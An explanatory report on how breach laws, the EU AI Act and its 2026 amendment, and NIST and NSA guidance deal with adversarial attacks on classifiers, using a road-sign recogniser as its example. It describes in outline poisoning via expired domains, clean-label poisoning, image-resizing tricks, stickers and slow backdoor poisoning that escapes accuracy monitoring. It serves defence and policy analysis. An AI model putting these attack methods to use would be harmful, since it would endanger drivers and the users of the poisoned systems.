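Breach-notification laws require companies to report many data breaches but mostly don't cover attacks that make AI models misclassify inputs. Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, the state's breach-notification law, defines a breach more narrowly, as the unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information.

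The two laws also differ on what counts as personal data. Under the GDPR, a recognisable face in a street photograph is personal data, and a number plate usually is too. California's law covers login details for online accounts and listed combinations of data, such as a name with a driving-licence number.

| Event at the car maker | Breach under the GDPR? | Breach under California's law? |
|---|---|---|
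| A thief copies the image database | Yes, if it shows identifiable people | Only if it contains the listed kinds of information |
| An intruder swaps labels in the database | Probably, if the intruder had access to pictures of people | No, if the intruder copied nothing |
| An attacker puts a poisoned picture on an expired domain | No | No |
| Someone puts a sticker on a road sign | No | No |

Both definitions include integrity in some form, but only the integrity of personal data, not of a model's answers. The GDPR would cover an intruder who altered a patient's record but not a sticker that made a car run a stop sign, even though the sticker could do far more harm.

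This may be one reason there are so few records of real attacks on classifiers. A company that discovers a theft of customer data often has to tell the authorities and the customers, but neither law requires it to report a sticker or a poisoned picture. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024), it has its own rules on security and incident reporting, which apply alongside the GDPR. The Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on serious harm, such as a death, so it would not cover a sticker that someone noticed before a crash.

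### A vulnerability note without a patch

In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned in a vulnerability note that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent can force it to give any wrong answer the attacker wants. According to the note, this takes from seconds to weeks of work on ordinary computers.

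Normally, CERT/CC notifies the makers of an affected product, and its note links to their fixes. In this case it notified nobody, because the flaw lies in a method that many companies use and most don't disclose. CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. The page shows a severity score of 0 because the scoring form is blank.

The note advises developers to train and test models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety, and to add other protections around the model. It also warns that cleaning the input or hiding the gradient doesn't work against an attacker who expects it. This advice still holds, except that the later defences against image-resizing attacks do clean the input and have withstood adaptive attacks.

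The note describes the flaw less accurately, defining it as the existence of an altered input within "some arbitrary" distance that gets a different label. Taken literally, this is false, because a network's scores change continuously. If "stop" scores clearly highest for a picture, a small enough change to the picture won't change the label. The mention of gradient descent is also too narrow, since spammers fooled naive Bayes filters, which count words, and adversarial examples transfer to decision trees. The note acknowledges that other kinds of model have weaknesses but doesn't cover them.

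The public register of software vulnerabilities lists a demonstrated attack on Proofpoint's email filter as CVE-2019-20634. The filter included its scores in email headers, so an attacker could collect them and train a copy of the model. Removing the scores makes the model harder to copy, but it doesn't change which emails the model misclassifies.

### Europe's duty to resist attacks

The AI Act puts a duty on the maker of a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk AI system must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Paragraph 5 requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

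- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

A sticker alters the system's output, so it falls under this wording even though nobody gains access to the system. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks as cyberattacks. The Act thus avoids the question that troubled Calo and colleagues, but only because it regulates makers and doesn't make it a crime to put up the sticker.

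Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and no perturbation budget. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A maker could reasonably ask whether a model that misclassifies a quarter of altered pictures, as the best one on RobustBench does, is resilient enough.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for most systems, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device.

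According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. For a classifier, how long this exemption lasts depends largely on whether retraining counts as such a change.

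The amended text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts motor vehicles and other products in Section B of an annex from nearly all the high-risk rules, including Article 15. For now, that article therefore doesn't apply to the maker of a road-sign recogniser for cars. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* instead requires regulators to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they write detailed safety rules for vehicles. Bird & Bird's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* explained in 2023 that the requirements would reach cars later, through the approval process that every new type of vehicle must pass.

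Article 109 covers only AI systems that are safety components. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term to exclude systems that merely assist the user. A recogniser that only shows the speed limit on the dashboard may therefore not be covered, unless its failure would endanger people. One that controls the brakes would almost certainly be covered.

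The amendment contains another shortcut for high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If such a system meets certain conditions in that act, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. One condition is that the maker's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands, so ordinary software security shouldn't formally be enough. Whether it is enough in practice will depend on how closely anyone examines the declaration.

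Late technical standards were the main reason for the delay. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but in 2026 no such standard yet existed for the security of AI systems. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft whose scope repeats the list in Article 15 almost word for word. According to the German standards body DIN (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026.

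The organisations that write European standards have also allowed some of their AI standards to skip the final vote if the first round of consultation goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will then deal with any comments in the next version. If the security draft takes this route, a weakness that an expert pointed out in July 2026 may not be corrected until the second edition.

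### Voluntary guidance

The two most detailed official documents on these attacks are voluntary. The first is the taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025, written by Vassilev and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. One of them, Hyrum Anderson, also worked on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The taxonomy sets no legal standard and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, since that depends on the application.

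Its main contribution is a common vocabulary. Each type of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so two companies that used the codes in their incident records could compare those records. The index covers predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and method and has no entries for particular routes into the data, so an incident record would also have to note, for example, that a poisoned picture came from an expired domain or exploited the resizing program.

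The second document is the joint guidance on AI data security of May 2025. It comes from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, together with the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten general practices, including hashes, digital signatures, access controls and encryption, and discusses three risks in more detail: data from outside suppliers, maliciously modified data, and drift.

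The guidance has much less on attacks at inference. It mentions adversarial examples as something that attackers "may introduce" into datasets, and the measures it lists against them, such as filtering the training data, don't stop an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign. Adversarial testing appears only in a table of the system's life cycle, as one of several steps before deployment. This is a reasonable limit for a document about data security, but a company that followed it fully would still be exposed to most of the attacks on cars in the research literature.

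The agencies acknowledge that filtering web-scale training data is a "best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it. They also report that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, but that figure is closer to the chance that a single malicious edit succeeds.

### Four attacks on the road-sign pipeline

Suppose the car maker adopts all the main recommendations, and also gives its cars a map and a second sensor. Four attackers try to make its cars miss a stop sign:

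- The first buys an expired domain listed in a public dataset and replaces its speed-limit pictures with photographs of stop signs bearing a small yellow square.
- The second posts a photograph of a speed-limit sign, subtly altered so that its features match those of a particular stop sign. The workers label it correctly.
- The third posts a photograph that shows a speed-limit sign at full size and a stop sign with a yellow square after shrinking.
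- The fourth puts a sticker on the stop sign.

| Control | Expired domain | Correctly labelled poison | Resizing trick | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Detects it if the curator hashed the pictures and the download program checks | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Digital signature | Valid, unless it covers the hashes of the original pictures | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Access control | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
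| Encryption | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Anomaly filter on training data | Likely to detect it | May detect it | Likely to detect it, but only after shrinking | Never receives the camera frame |
| Adversarial testing | Finds the backdoor if testers try a yellow square | Finds the error if testers use that stop sign | Finds the weakness if tests include resizing | Shows beforehand how vulnerable the model is |
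| Second sensor or map | Can catch the wrong answer | Can catch the wrong answer | Can catch the wrong answer | Can catch the wrong answer |

Hashes and signatures stop only the first attack, and only if the curator made them before the domain changed hands. If the company makes its own when the picture arrives, they protect the poisoned version. A signature proves who approved the data, which is little help if that person was deceived.

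Access control and encryption don't detect any of the four attacks. The attackers never log in to the company's systems, so there is no refused login to investigate. Encrypting the download doesn't help with the expired domain, because its new owner can get a valid certificate and send the poisoned picture over a secure connection. These controls are still necessary against ordinary break-ins.

Whether the anomaly filter catches the resizing attack depends on where the company puts it. A filter that checks the full-size photograph will find nothing wrong, while one that checks the shrunken version can easily find a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The NSA guidance recommends filtering during preprocessing but doesn't specify whether to filter before or after resizing. Poisoned images with correct labels are hard to detect at either point.

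Adversarial testing can reveal all four problems in principle, but testers have to guess what the attacker will do. A standard test with small pixel changes won't include a yellow square. Testers who feed the network pictures already the right size won't test the resizing program.

The second sensor and the map are the only controls in the table that don't depend on the altered pictures. Calo and colleagues suggest that a car might still recognise an altered stop sign with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It could detect the sign's octagonal shape, but it would be much less useful against the tape that turned a 35 into an 85, because speed limit signs have the same shape whatever the number. A map could help with both signs.

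The map and camera will also differ when nobody has tampered with a sign. If the map is wrong about one sign in 200 and someone has altered one sign in a million, an outdated map causes about 5,000 mismatches for every one caused by an attack. A mismatch is a good reason to slow down and save the frame, but very weak evidence of tampering.

The car also needs a rule for when the camera and the map disagree. If it stops whenever either one shows a stop sign, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to defeat both. But the same rule helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because fooling the camera is then enough. If the car stops only when both show one, it will ignore the fake sign, but also every real sign put up since the last map update.

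### Gradual and abrupt changes

Not all of the joint guidance's examples fit its rule that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. One cause of drift it lists is a change of units earlier in the data pipeline, such as from miles to kilometres, which would suddenly make a model's answers unreliable without any attacker. For the road-sign recogniser, the first heavy snowfall, a new type of camera or an update to the resizing program could have the same effect.

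An attack can also be gradual. If the company retrains its model every month on new pictures from the web, an attacker can add ten poisoned pictures a month. After about two years, the attacker will have added 250, the number of documents that gave language models a backdoor in tests by Souly and colleagues. A well-made backdoor wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures at any point.

The sticker abruptly changes how cars read one sign, but the effect on overall accuracy is too small for the rule to detect. Suppose the company's cars read 10 million signs a day and get 99 per cent right, which leaves 100,000 errors. If 500 cars pass the altered sign and all of them misread it, accuracy falls from 99 to 98.995 per cent. Even if errors were completely random, their number would typically vary by about 300 from day to day, and changes in weather and traffic would add far more. To measure accuracy,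 the company would also need the correct answers, which it doesn't have for ordinary driving.

Monitoring each sign separately would work much better. If 500 cars a day used to classify the sign at a junction as "stop" and all of them classify it as "speed limit" from Tuesday onwards, the change is obvious. But the road authority may have replaced the sign on Monday night, so someone still has to look at the pictures from that junction to find the cause.

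### Why the stages are hard to secure together

The first difficulty is that nobody owns the whole pipeline. A photograph of a stop sign may pass from a website to a dataset curator, a labelling firm and the company that trains the base model before it affects how a car behaves. Volunteers may maintain the program that shrinks the photograph, and the road authority owns the sign. Each party can check its own part and find nothing wrong. In the resizing attack, for example, the curator published the file unaltered, the worker labelled what was visible, and the program shrank the picture correctly.

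To connect these owners, the guidance recommends that buyers ask suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free from known compromised data. An honest supplier can sign this and still deliver a compromised product, because the certificate covers only what the supplier knows about.

The AI Act relies on contracts between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. In the version published by the Future of Life Institute, they must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption is understandable, since volunteers might otherwise stop sharing their work, but it means that the maker alone has to find out whether a free image-resizing library ignores most of the pixels.

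Retraining on data from users can turn an attack at inference into a poisoning attack. Suppose the cars send pictures of signs back to the company, labelled with the model's own answers to save labour. If a sticker on a stop sign misleads 500 cars in a day, the company receives 500 pictures of that sign labelled "speed limit", and the retrained model may associate the sticker with speed limits. But the pictures would be much alike, so the model might not make the same mistake at other junctions.

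Article 15 of the AI Act requires the makers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The joint guidance advises handling user feedback as securely as the original training data and revalidating the model each time new data is added. For a company that retrains every month, this means repeating the adversarial tests each time. Retraining also invalidates any proof that small changes to a given picture can't alter the model's answer, because the proof applied to the old weights.

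Some protections conflict. The NSA guidance recommends decentralised learning for privacy. With this method, each car trains a shared model on its own pictures and sends back only the resulting changes. The company then holds no street photographs that could be stolen, but it also can't inspect them for poison. The guidance also recommends a permanent record of every change to the data, while acknowledging that companies may need to delete old material. If the company erases a picture at a driver's request, it may lose evidence it would need to trace a model's poisoning.

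Finally, most of these measures reduce accuracy, require more computing power or shrink the dataset. The hash check that stops the expired-domain attack would have left users of Conceptual Captions 3M with a third of the original dataset. Adversarial training takes about eight times the usual computation, so a company that retrains every month would need the computing power of about 96 ordinary training runs a year instead of 12. Its cars would probably also misread more unaltered signs.
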